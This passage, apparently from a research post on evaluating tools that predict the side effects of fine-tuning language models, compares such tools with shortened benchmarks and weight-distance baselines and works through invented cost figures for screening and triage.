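A tool can be accurate without giving developers any information they couldn't have gotten more easily. Incremental validity is how much a tool's output improves predictions made from information already available.

Where a benchmark exists, the obvious alternative to a prediction tool is to run the benchmark. If the benchmark also supplies the labels, no tool can be more accurate on them, so the tool can only save money or time. Evaluators should therefore compare the tool with a shortened benchmark that costs as much to run as the tool does. Giving a model 100 of the 1,523 harmful requests might reveal a general loss of refusal more reliably than an adapter does.

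Another alternative is to describe the intervention to a chatbot and ask what will change. GPT-4o did about as well as MNEME on one of Kassem and colleagues' tests. Yoshida and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models directly. In the earlier version of their paper, this method scored 13.5 when both the models and the topics were new, compared with 26.7 for random guessing. It probably scored so far below chance because many answers lacked the required wording and were counted as wrong. A separate chatbot, given the training data or a description of it and a list of allowed answers, would be a fairer comparison.

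The cheapest alternative may be to measure how far the weights moved:

D = √Σ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are the values of weight i before and after the intervention. Let r_D and r_T be the correlations of this distance and of the tool's score with the true side effect, and let r_DT be their correlation with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation in the side effect:

R² = (r_D² + r_T² − 2 × r_D × r_T × r_DT) / (1 − r_DT²)

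If r_D is 0.55, r_T is 0.60 and r_DT is 0.80, the distance alone explains 30 percent of the variance and the tool alone explains 36 percent. Together they explain 37 percent, only 7 points more than the distance alone. Researchers should calculate this gain on interventions they didn't use to fit the formula, because adding any predictor improves the fit to old data.

The distance is a single number for the whole model, so it can't show whether the damage is to refusals or to chemistry. A tool could add much more by making this distinction. Researchers should test whether it correctly ranks different side effects within the same model, as well as whether it correctly ranks models by how much they changed.

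The probe also matters for incremental validity because it uses the same kind of internal information as the adapters without generating an answer in words. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters may work much like simple classifiers. They expect adapters to have a clearer advantage in free-form reports, which a probe can't write.

### When a cheap screen pays for itself

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 200 fine-tuned models and 20 of them have a serious side effect. A full check of one model, including expert reviewers, costs $2,000 and always finds the effect if it is there. A tool costs $5 per model, catches 80 percent of the affected models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

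Checking every model costs $400,000. The tool flags 34 models, 16 of them correctly, so running it and then checking only those models costs $69,000. This saves the company $331,000 but misses four affected models. The company should use the tool if releasing an affected model costs less than about $83,000, and otherwise check every model.

In general, let s be the cost of the screen, C the cost of a full check, q the share of models flagged, π the share affected and a the tool's sensitivity. Screening is cheaper overall if the loss L from each missed effect satisfies

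L < (C × (1 − q) − s) / (π × (1 − a))

The saving depends heavily on the cost of the full check. Scoring one model's answers to the 1,523 requests might cost a cent per answer, or about $15 in total. If the tool still costs $5 per model, the limit falls from $83,000 to about $380. Running the benchmark on every model would then make more sense for almost any serious side effect.

Training an adapter also requires labels. Scoring 213 models would cost about $3,200 at a cent per answer. The screen saves less than $8 per model compared with running the benchmark, so the company would have to screen about 425 more models to recover that cost.

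The highest acceptable loss per miss also depends on whether the tool's accuracy carries over to unmeasured effects. If the tool catches 80 percent of measured effects but only 40 percent of the effect that matters here, it misses 12 models instead of four. With the $2,000 check, the limit then falls from about $83,000 to $29,000 per miss. A company that relied on the published sensitivity could choose the screen when checking every model would have been cheaper.

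For a rare but very harmful effect, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, no plausible saving from skipping tests would justify missing it, so the tool can't safely replace testing for that effect, even if it's accurate by ordinary standards. The tool's sensitivity could also fall once developers rely on it. If they adjust their training until it stops raising flags, they may keep the side effects it can't detect.

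### The case for triage

Most developers don't have the resources to fully check every model, so the realistic choice is often between using a tool to decide what to check and having no guide. If the company can run only 34 full checks and picks models at random, it will find three or four of the 20 affected ones. If it checks the models the tool flags instead, it will find 16. Even if the tool catches only 40 percent of the affected models, the company will find eight or nine by checking every flagged model and using the remaining checks on models picked at random.

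The case for using imperfect tools for triage is strong, because choosing which models to test requires much weaker evidence than replacing the tests does. The tool only has to find affected models more often than the developer's usual way of choosing, at a reasonable cost. Yoshida and colleagues propose their adapter for this role, as a "cheap first-pass diagnostic" before full benchmark tests. People keep uploading fine-tuned models to public sites, and running a full set of tests on every variant is expensive. A tool that writes free-form reports may also suggest a side effect that nobody had thought to test for, and a developer can then design a test for it.

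Medical educators make a similar distinction. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* evaluates a checklist for preparing a surgical robot and concludes that the evidence supports using it to give trainees feedback (formative use), but not yet to accredit them. Accreditation errors are more serious because a wrongly accredited trainee may go on to treat patients, whereas one given poor feedback can practise again.

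Triage is safe only if developers treat an unflagged model as untested. They should keep the checks they would have run anyway for the most serious effects, and spend part of the budget on a random sample of unflagged models. But with four affected models among 166 unflagged ones, a random check of 20 has about a 60 percent chance of finding none of them, so developers would have to combine the results of many such checks to learn how often the tool misses the effects they care about.
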